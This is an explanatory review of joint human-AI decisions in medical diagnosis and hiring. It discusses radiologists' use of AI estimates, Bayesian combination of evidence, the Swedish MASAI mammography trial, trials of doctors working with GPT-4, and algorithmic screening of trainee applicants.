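# Joint human and AI decisions in medical diagnosis and hiring

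## What a joint human and AI decision is, and why diagnosis and hiring are hard cases

A joint human and AI decision is one in which an AI system supplies part of the input, and people gather the rest, weigh all of it and are responsible for the result. In a hospital, software may estimate the likelihood of each of several diseases from a chest X-ray, while a radiologist reads the same image and signs the report. In a company, software may score applicants on an online test before a recruiter picks whom to interview. Each of these decisions follows a co-decision design, a procedure that sets what the AI contributes and when, who combines it with human judgment, and who is responsible for the result. Two hospitals that buy the same software can use quite different designs.

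Suppose a patient has had fevers, joint pain and a rash on and off for eight months. Her physician asks about her history, examines her, orders blood tests and reads the results. The physician then draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and either treats the most likely one or keeps testing. Three weeks later the patient comes back and they both learn how good the guess was. Or suppose an employer has one opening and 500 applicants. Somebody has to read the CVs, decide how much each quality should count, interview a few people and make an offer. A careful employer also checks a year later how the new employee is doing.

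In both diagnosis and hiring, people gather information, interpret it, weigh it, decide, and later review the outcome. AI can be involved in any of these steps. A chatbot can take the patient's history before the physician comes in. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can answer questions and hold conversations, can propose a differential diagnosis or comment on the physician's. Ranking software can, in effect, determine which 30 of 500 CVs a recruiter opens. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that designers should choose the degree of automation separately for each activity, since some parts of a job may be ready for it when others are not.

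A change at one link tends to affect the others. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who marks a referral for heart surgery as an emergency because the quota for non-emergency referrals has run out. Whoever handles the referral next, with or without software, starts from distorted information.

*Hiring Algorithms* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) reports on seven months of observing such a chain at a multinational it calls MultiCo, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee posts. Applicants first played computer games meant to measure traits such as assertiveness, and an algorithm turned the results into a percentage match with the company's top performers. Staff in human resources (HR) rejected those below a threshold. The rest recorded a video interview, which HR staff scored by hand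 because they thought the algorithm's video scores were unreliable. Junior managers then ran role-plays and interviews, and a panel of senior managers made the final choice. HR had insisted on a person at every step, but the game score still largely determined who reached the later steps. For example, one sales manager could not hire the sales team's own intern, who had scored 30%.

### Thin data

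Data are thin when there are too few relevant past cases with known outcomes to train or test a predictor reliably. Rare diseases are the clearest example. Together they affect an estimated 300 million people, according to LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* (2026), and a confirmed diagnosis can take more than five years, but a hospital may see any one of them only a few times in a decade. Data on how patients fare after diagnosis are even scarcer. The trade press article *Precision Medicine Faces Small Cohort Data Challenge* explains that it is usually clearer which disease a patient had than how the patient later fared, because outcomes depend on many factors over a long time and the records are often incomplete.

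AI may still be useful when patient records are scarce. LabMedica also reports that DeepRare, a system from Shanghai, outperformed experienced clinicians at identifying rare diseases. Its developers built it on DeepSeek-V3, a general LLM, according to the medical publisher JMIR. The training text of such a model probably includes many published descriptions of diseases, so it may need fewer patient records than a predictor trained from scratch. It still needs testing, though, and a hospital with four past cases of a disease cannot calculate a useful error rate from them.

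Data can also be scarce for a common disease if the local patients or clinics differ from those in the training set. Wilson and colleagues describe a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. It did well in a study of Indian patients, but when clinics in Thailand adopted it, researchers found poor image quality, unreliable connections and awkward changes to the clinics' routines, none of which had come up before. Age can matter as much as place. Sepsis, in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection, kills both children and adults, but Sokol and colleagues note that many findings from adults do not apply to children, who themselves fall into six physiologically distinct groups.

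Employers often have less evidence to learn from than doctors do. MultiCo had almost 200,000 employees, but its algorithm's profile of a top performer was based on 40 of them. An employer that fills a post once in ten years has no comparable data, and employers in general see the work of only the people they hire.

### Unclear objectives, and the proxies that replace them

A decision's objective is unclear when people cannot state it as one agreed measure, and more data would not settle it. Diagnosis often has this problem because it has to guide treatment, keep the patient comfortable and limit cost at once. For the patient with the fevers, a biopsy might identify the disease exactly without changing her treatment. Skipping it would make the diagnosis less accurate but might still be the better decision.

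Sepsis treatment involves the same conflict at a larger scale. Early antibiotics save lives, so doctors give them on suspicion. By some estimates that Sokol and colleagues cite, more than 98% of newborns treated this way do not need the antibiotics or get them for too long. Overuse also breeds resistant bacteria that will harm other patients later. Doctors cannot work out from data alone how many unnecessary courses one early rescue is worth.

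Developers get around this by using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Sokol and colleagues argue that the most common proxy in medicine is the doctor's own decision. Developers train a model to reproduce what doctors did because that gives them something definite to optimise and to compare with human experts, but the model also learns the doctors' errors. For example, the current definition of sepsis in children requires a confirmed or suspected infection, and in practice "suspected" means that a physician ordered a microbiological test. Physicians order too many of these tests, so a model that fits such records well will partly be predicting physicians' ordering habits.

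Careful researchers also need proxies, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested radiologists against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, so "accuracy" in their experiment means agreement with that panel. This seems a reasonable choice, since a patient would probably gain from a diagnosis closer to what five experts think, and the results held up under other ways of building the standard.

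In hiring, the usual proxy is a supervisor's rating, and supervisors disagree. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and put the agreement between supervisors rating the same worker at 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other jobs. A figure of 0.65 is usually taken to mean that a second supervisor would not reproduce about a third of the variation in one supervisor's ratings. Other employers use a cruder proxy, such as whether the person is still in the job after a month.

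MultiCo chose its 40 top performers by their appraisal scores, so the algorithm's target was the traits of employees whose bosses had rated them highly. Human assessors turned down candidates with match scores of 92%, and a candidate whom the algorithm would have rejected got an offer. The HR manager wondered whether the AI assessment worked, and the manager of the AI team wondered whether the human assessment did. Neither had an independent measure of a good trainee to settle the question. Some managers objected to the target and feared that the company would be "cloning people".

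Fairness is a second objective of hiring, and it is no clearer than the first. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which deals with a Danish recruitment agency, notes that researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures and that no single one is universally correct. Building a proxy for fairness into software can settle a dispute that people are still having. At MultiCo, HR wanted the same threshold for everybody, while rejected candidates wanted a real chance to show what they could do. In their later article on the company, *Is There Fairness in AI?* (2025), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman conclude that the use of AI favoured HR's version of fairness and crowded out the practices of other experts.

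### Six questions about any design

Wilson and colleagues reviewed 70 studies that tested clinical decision software under realistic working conditions. They classified the studies along eight dimensions, such as how much of the clinician's task the software covers and how much information the clinician and software share. Six simpler questions cover most of these dimensions and also apply to hiring.

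1. What does the AI contribute? It may be a probability, a ranked list, a set of interview notes or an alarm. The form matters. Software that only raises alarms leaves staff unable to tell a negative result from a breakdown. In one skin cancer study, a bare verdict on whether a lesion was malignant helped clinicians less than other forms of support, because they had to choose among seven types of lesion.
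2. When does the contribution arrive? A physician who writes down a diagnosis first and then looks at the AI's is less exposed to anchoring, the pull of the first opinion seen. Wilson and colleagues recognise that order can matter but leave it out of their dimensions, because the realistic studies they found had little evidence on it.
3. What information has the AI had? In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues the software had only the X-ray, while some radiologists also had the patient's clinical history. People can shape the AI's input without meaning to. When software listens in on emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, what it picks up depends on what the dispatcher happens to ask.
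4. Who combines the inputs? In about 85% of the 70 studies the design paired one person with one algorithm. A panel of managers or a fixed voting rule can also do the combining.
5. Who can overrule whom? In 49 of the studies a clinician could accept or reject the software's suggestion. In most of the others the person simply carried out its decision. Wilson and colleagues found no study in which human and AI were peers, each giving an opinion that some agreed procedure then merged, though they expected designers to try it soon.
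6. Who answers for the result? None of the eight dimensions covers this. Wilson and colleagues take accountability to belong to humans alone, which narrows the field without picking out a person.

The formal answer to the fifth question can differ from what happens on the ward. A clinician with full authority to reject alerts may stop reading them if they are constant, and one who is supposed to follow the software may start second-guessing it without saying so.

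### When the pair does better, and how it goes wrong

A design achieves complementarity when human and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats this as a yes-or-no property. Write L_H for the human's error over a set of cases, L_AI for the AI's and L_HAI for the pair's. The pair achieves complementarity if

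L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI).

Suppose a doctor misses 10 tumours in 100 and the software misses 8. If together they miss 5, the result is called complementarity, because the pair misses fewer than either would alone. If together they miss 9, the doctor has improved, but patients would have done better with the software alone.

The second result is closer to the average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people without it by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons where the experimenters also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = -0.35). The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI. Results vary enormously between experiments,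 so the averages are a poor guide to any particular clinic or employer. Pairs did better where people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory and do not claim that dividing the work caused the gain.

The definition is also difficult to apply to hard cases, because computing the three errors requires knowing the right answer for every case. When data are scarce or the objective is unclear, nobody knows those answers, so an employer can show complementarity only relative to a proxy for the right answer.

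Human and AI pairs fail in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, in which a person accepts an AI's output when their own evidence should have led them to reject it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, as when a clinician overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it.

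Automation neglect means giving an AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, then sees that a usually reliable system puts it at 90%. Raising the estimate only to 25% without a good reason would be automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues found that neglect was the main error among the radiologists they studied. Neglect and overreliance call for opposite remedies, so a hospital that trains its staff to distrust the software may reduce overreliance but cause neglect.

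### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the software gives a scan a low score, the radiologist agrees, and the patient turns out to have had a tumour. "Who is responsible?" can then mean four different things.

Someone who asks who is responsible for a missed tumour may mean one of four things. The first is what caused the miss. The software's low score partly caused it, as did the radiologist's reading and perhaps a blurred image. Software can be a cause in the same sense as a faulty lamp. The second is who had a duty over the result before anything went wrong. The radiologist had to read the scan with care, the hospital had to check that the software suited its patients, and the developer had to test it. The third is who is to blame, which usually requires that a person could have known better and acted otherwise. A radiologist who did everything a competent colleague would have done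 may be a cause of the miss and have had a duty to look for the tumour, and still not be to blame. The fourth is who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to compensate the patient. That depends on local law, and an employer can be liable for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong itself.

Sokol and colleagues hold that responsibility becomes unclear under full automation but stays with humans when AI only supplies supporting information. That seems right for duty but is less certain for blame, because the person with the duty may have had no practical way to catch the error. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. The recruiter at the end of a hiring chain is in a similar position, answering for a shortlist without having seen the people removed earlier because of a score. Doctors also face pressure to follow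 the software. Sokol and colleagues note that overriding software with a better record than the experts could count as malpractice, though they doubt that many such records are reliable.

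## Radiologists with an AI estimate: combining judgments or dividing the work

In the simplest co-decision design, a doctor sees an AI's estimate and then makes the decision. Agarwal and colleagues tested this design on 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for teleradiology companies, whose staff read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It estimated the probabilities of common findings from the image alone.

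The experimenters gave every radiologist the X-ray and, depending on the condition, the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This information can substantially change how a radiologist reads an image. For example, a white patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

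In the largest version of the experiment, 159 radiologists read different patients' X-rays in each of the four conditions. The group in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. With these repeat readings, the researchers could measure how much the AI's estimate changed a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray.

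For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present and recorded whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers made the answer key by averaging the probabilities from the panel of five chest specialists, who had both the image and the history. They counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. A radiologist's error was the distance between the estimate and the key, so estimating 30% for an absent finding was an error of 0.30. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (whitened areas of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The average error on these was 0.22.

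The AI by itself outperformed 78% of the radiologists at distinguishing patients with a finding from those without it. Radiologists who got the AI's estimates moved toward them, narrowing the average gap by 18%. But they were no more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. Unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to explain the result, since every radiologist saw 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand and about 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either.

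The flat average combines gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's estimate was close to zero, meaning the finding was probably absent, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The estimates also helped radiologists who were unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Extra information should never reduce accuracy on average if people use it correctly, so the losses suggest that the radiologists made mistakes in combining the AI's estimates with their own.

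### How the two estimates should combine

Bayes' rule gives the correct combination, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more often that evidence turns up in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Two pieces of evidence are independent if, once we know whether the patient has the disease, knowing one does not help to predict the other. In that case

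odds after = odds before × LR of the radiologist's evidence × LR of the AI's evidence.

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia. The radiologist's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, which takes the odds from 1/9 to 3/9, or a probability of 25%. The AI's estimate has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the two are independent, perhaps because the radiologist relied on the history and the AI on the image, the odds become 1/9 × 3 × 6 = 2, which is a probability of 67%.

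Now suppose that the radiologist relied only on a shadow in the X-ray, and that the AI's estimate already takes the same shadow into account. The AI's factor of 6 then includes the radiologist's factor of 3, so the AI adds only a factor of 2. The odds are 1/9 × 3 × 2 = 6/9, a probability of 40%. A radiologist who multiplied by the full 6 would count the shadow twice and arrive at 67%.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. The right answer depends on how much the evidence behind the two estimates overlaps. A radiologist cannot tell this from the estimates themselves, because measuring the overlap takes many cases with known diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues had enough data to estimate the overlap and calculated that an ideal combination would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

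### Why the radiologists did not gain

To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a weighted version of Bayes' rule to the repeat readings:

log(final odds) = b × log(LR of the AI's evidence) + d × log(the radiologist's own odds).

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1 and uses only the part of the AI's likelihood ratio that is new to them, which is 2 in the shadow example. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, with no allowance for overlap. So the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight (automation neglect) and treated it as independent of their own evidence (correlation neglect).

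In the pneumonia example, the fitted weights move the radiologist's estimate from 25% to 38%. The errors nearly cancel if the radiologist and the AI relied on the same shadow, because the correct estimate is then 40%. But 38% is far too low if their evidence was independent, since the correct estimate would be 67%.

Automation neglect cannot explain the harm by itself. A radiologist who merely gives the AI too little weight adjusts their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so their decision changes only when the full evidence supports the change. Correlation neglect can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, and the AI's estimate, which takes in everything the radiologist noticed and more, is 25%. The right answer is 25%. But 25% is higher than the 10% the radiologist would have assumed before seeing any evidence,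 so if it is treated as independent evidence, it favors pneumonia with a likelihood ratio of 3. With the fitted weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to 48%.

The readings fit this account. In 22.5% of them, correlation neglect should have moved the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and the AI's estimates raised the average error by 0.042. In 25.1%, it should have moved the estimate in the right direction but not too far, and the error fell by 0.095. In the other 52.4%, it should have moved the estimate in the right direction but possibly too far, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by their shares of the readings, these changes nearly cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues also found that fear of lawsuits did not make radiologists revise their estimates only upwards, since the radiologists lowered them when the AI's estimate was near zero.

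Training radiologists to trust the AI fully, without teaching them about overlap, would therefore correct their neglect of its estimates but could make some readings worse. In the last example, a radiologist who gave the AI full weight would go from 40% to 67%, when the right answer is 25%.

The fitted weights describe a typical radiologist, but individuals varied. The AI's estimates improved the average accuracy of 48% of them. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same 227 radiologists to see who gained. When Martin scored each answer as right or wrong on 15 findings, accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with the AI, or about one error fewer in 190 judgments. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. Among radiologists of equal accuracy, those with better calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often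 they are right, also tended to gain more. The calibration result is fragile, since it loses statistical significance under two other measures of calibration.

### When a pair can beat both of its members

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out in theory when someone who double counts can still achieve complementarity. They start from an identity:

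gain from the AI = value of its new information − cost of misusing it.

The value of the AI's new information is how much it would improve the decisions of a perfect reasoner who already had the human's evidence. A very accurate AI may therefore add little for an expert who has already taken in most of the information it uses. If misusing the AI's estimate harms the human's decisions more than the new information would improve them, the human does better without the AI.

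To get exact conditions, Amin and colleagues model a person who estimates a quantity and pays for the squared error. Let p, h and a be the precision (one divided by the variance) of the prior knowledge, the human's evidence and the AI's evidence. Let λ be the share of the AI's information that the human already has. The person weighs everything correctly except for ignoring the overlap. The expected errors of the human, the AI and the pair are then

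L_H = 1/(p + h)

L_AI = 1/(p + a)

L_HAI = 1/(p + h + a) + 2λa/(p + h + a)²

The last term is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when λ is zero. Even a weak AI helps the human if λ is below one half, but if λ is above one half, the AI does harm until a exceeds (p + h)(2λ − 1). In both cases, a sufficiently strong AI does better without the human. If λ exceeds 1/2 + h/(2(p + h)), the AI becomes good enough to work alone before it becomes good enough to help, so the pair is never the best choice. The table applies these formulas to a case where the prior knowledge and the human's evidence are equally precise.

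| Share of the AI's information that the human already has | The pair does best when the AI's evidence is |
|---|---|
| 25% | less than 2.6 times as precise as the human's |
| 67% | between 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise |
| 75% or more | never |

With two-thirds overlap, pairing a person with an AI is worthwhile only if the AI is about as good as the person. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually do better than the pair if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. But in the same model, a person who allowed for overlap would always do at least as well with the AI as either would alone. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what experts miss, which would lower λ.

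The thresholds themselves are a poor guide for a clinic because the model includes only double counting, while the radiologists in the experiment also underweighted the AI. Measuring λ in real diagnosis also remains future work.

### Giving each case to one party

If radiologists are bad at combining an AI's estimate with their own judgment, a hospital can avoid asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital might use the AI's probability for each X-ray to assign the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI's estimate. A radiologist costs about $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. The best rule for assigning cases minimises the cost of reading plus the cost of wrong decisions. The researchers inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a miss.

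Few cases are best handled by a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. When the AI's probability is near zero, the estimate helps radiologists, but the AI alone does better and needs no paid reading time. When the probability is intermediate, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do better without seeing its estimate. For airspace opacity, the AI should handle nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs so much that reading time hardly matters, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's estimate. Compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case, that policy makes fewer costly errors and saves about $4.90 per patient.

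The researchers conclude that radiologists should mostly divide cases with AI rather than use its estimates, unless training can correct their errors in combining evidence. That condition matters because, by the researchers' calculation, radiologists who combined evidence perfectly should see the AI's estimate in many more cases. A formula or a vote could also combine the radiologist's judgment with the AI's estimate, though radiologists might then change what they report.

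The calculation is limited because it treats one finding at a time, while a real report covers many. Radiologists may also read the remaining cases differently if they know that the easy ones have been removed. Too few patients had an AI probability above 80% to compare humans and AI in that range. Agarwal and colleagues also do not know how much harm a missed finding does, so they give results for a range of values, and the best division of work changes a great deal across that range.

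Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol argued more broadly for separate roles in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three models. In the first, AI does the early work, such as preparing the clinical context from health records, before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist goes first and AI drafts the report and follow-up recommendations. In the third, a triage step sends some cases to AI, some to a radiologist and some to both. A hospital could switch between models, for example using AI first for chest X-rays overnight and the radiologist first when teaching residents.

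Rajpurkar and Topol favour dividing the work because merging the two judgments invites both automation neglect and automation bias, according to a passage from their editorial quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI, radiologists*. The experiment supports the concern about neglect. The proposal still needs testing, as they acknowledge by calling for pilot programmes and openly shared results. Letting AI prepare the clinical context also seems risky, because the history was valuable in the experiment as evidence that the AI lacked. A radiologist who reads only an AI's summary of it may judge less independently of the AI.

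### Breast screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a design close to the triage model. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

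The software also showed the readers every score. For scores of 8 to 10, it marked suspicious areas, which readers could see after first reading the images without the marks. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a total of 105,915 women, with 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a better test than agreement with experts because it counts cancers that actually appeared.

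Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The counts were 82 and 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. They did not show that the procedure reduces interval cancers, since a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

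Sensitivity in the trial, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. This may be the trial's most important result for a country short of breast radiologists. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method.

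Overdiagnosis may account for some of the gain in sensitivity. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed within about two years without AI. Some are probably slow-growing cancers that treatment can now stop early. Others may never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which raises measured sensitivity without helping patients. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

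MASAI is also only partly a test of dividing the work. At least one radiologist read every mammogram and saw the AI's scores and marks, so the design mixed triage with assistance, and the trial cannot show which of them produced the benefit. It also cannot show complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone. It does show that, with this software, one experienced reader can safely replace two for about nine mammograms in ten.

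### Which of these conditions fail for rare diseases

Breast cancer is uncommon among women who attend screening. Screening or follow-up found it in about 8 in 1,000 women in the AI group. The design was still possible because there were many past cases. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsy-based annotations of more than 10,000 cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10, which gave the designers reason to think that a single reader would be enough for the other scores. Setting such a threshold takes many past cases, so it could not be done for a disease that a hospital has seen only four times.

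The outcome was also clear and known fairly soon. Radiologists had to determine only whether each woman had breast cancer, and tissue samples and two years of follow-up mostly showed whether she did. A patient with an undiagnosed rare disease may have any of thousands of conditions, and identifying the right one often takes much longer. Even with a good predictor, a trial like MASAI would not be feasible, because a trial of the same size would include about two patients with a disease that affects 1 person in 50,000.

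Yet combining evidence may be most valuable for rare diseases. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that 0.1% of patients have. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to start treatment. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the probability is 83%, which could not be reached if each case went to only one of them.

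But if the doctor and the AI relied on exactly the same evidence, the second flag adds no information and the probability is still 6.5%. A hospital can check the false alarm rate on its many healthy patients, but it has almost no patients with the disease on whom to check the detection rate and how often the doctor and the AI are both right. After two such flags, the sensible next step is probably a test based on evidence neither the doctor nor the AI has used, if one exists.

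## Doctor and language model each diagnose, then compare

A chest X-ray classifier gives probabilities for a few findings that its developers chose in advance. An LLM can read a written case and name any disease described in its training text, so a doctor can ask it for a full differential diagnosis and compare that with their own, as they might with a colleague's. Because both work from the same case, the model adds a second interpretation of the evidence but no new evidence. This is useful if the doctor overlooked something, but much less so if the model based its answer on the doctor's.

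This design grew out of a disappointing trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 US physicians to two groups. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and one group could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes (written patient cases used to test diagnosis). The vignettes came from real, unpublished cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

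For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. Only 4 of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. The other 15 were for plausible alternatives and sound use of evidence, so a score of 75% does not mean that a physician diagnosed 75% of the cases correctly.

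Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4's solo runs, while the physicians wrote their own. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might have helped the physicians, but, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial did not test this or any other explanation. Goh and colleagues also warn against using these results to justify letting an LLM diagnose alone, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case.

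The results may also depend on the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case than those without it.

### Two opinions and a synthesis

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) replaced the free-form chat with a fixed procedure. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and used the same six vignettes and scoring. Their AI was a version of GPT-4 customised only with detailed written instructions.

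The doctor and the AI each assess the case. The AI then writes a synthesis, a table that lists each proposed diagnosis, who proposed it (the doctor, the AI or both), and the AI's comments on the evidence for and against it. The doctor can discuss any of this with the AI before submitting an answer.

The researchers tested two orders. Forty-three doctors used the AI as a second opinion. They wrote down their answers using ordinary references, then pasted the case and those answers into the chat. After reading the AI's analysis and the synthesis, they had to keep or revise their original answers. Another 27 doctors used the AI as a first opinion. They pasted in only the case and read the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. The synthesis was optional for them.

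| Trial | Doctor without AI | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second | 87% |

The paper by Everett and colleagues gives two scores for the AI alone, 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The discussion gives a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is apparently the rounded median and the 87% the mean. The doctors' scores are means, which makes 87% the fairer comparison. That score comes from only 30 AI answers and was not significantly different from the scores of doctors with AI. Both groups of doctors scored slightly below the AI alone, so the trial provides no evidence of complementarity.

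The trial had no separate control group, so the 75% for doctors without AI is the average of the second-opinion doctors' own first answers. Their rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. The first-opinion comparison avoids this problem because it is between different doctors. The second-opinion doctors might have made less effort at first because they knew help was coming, which would distort that comparison, but this seems unlikely because their 75% is so close to the 74% in the earlier trial.

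Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the procedure because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. This is plausible, but 39% of the doctors in the later trial used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one. The second-opinion group's gain of 6.8 points also lies within the earlier trial's confidence interval.

It is not clear which order is better. The overall difference of 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10. But on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

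In the second-opinion group, the researchers also compared each doctor's answers before and after seeing the AI's. On the same four points, scores rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Eight cases went from no points to all four, while 11 of the 12 declines were by a single point. A one-point loss might mean a slightly worse choice of test or a missed diagnosis. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that judging the procedure's safety would require knowing how severe the errors were as well as how common.

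Conversation with the AI does not seem to have been essential. A third of the second-opinion doctors typed nothing beyond the required input, yet all of them changed at least one answer after reading the AI's. The AI did not always follow the procedure, leaving out the synthesis in 10% of second-opinion cases. It also told one doctor that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F had a fever, but the doctor noticed the mistake.

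### Anchoring in both directions

The first diagnosis may anchor the second. This is a familiar risk when a doctor reads the AI's answer first, and Everett and colleagues found that a doctor's answer can also anchor the AI.

The researchers compared 29 AI answers from each order, all on the same two vignettes, with the diagnoses that doctors in the second-opinion group wrote down. The AI's list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, without seeing any doctor's answers, and in 48% when the doctor went first. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The sample is small, and the researchers thought of the comparison only after reading the transcripts, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

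The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. This was not a strong safeguard, because an LLM generates its output from all the text it has received, including any text it is instructed to set aside.

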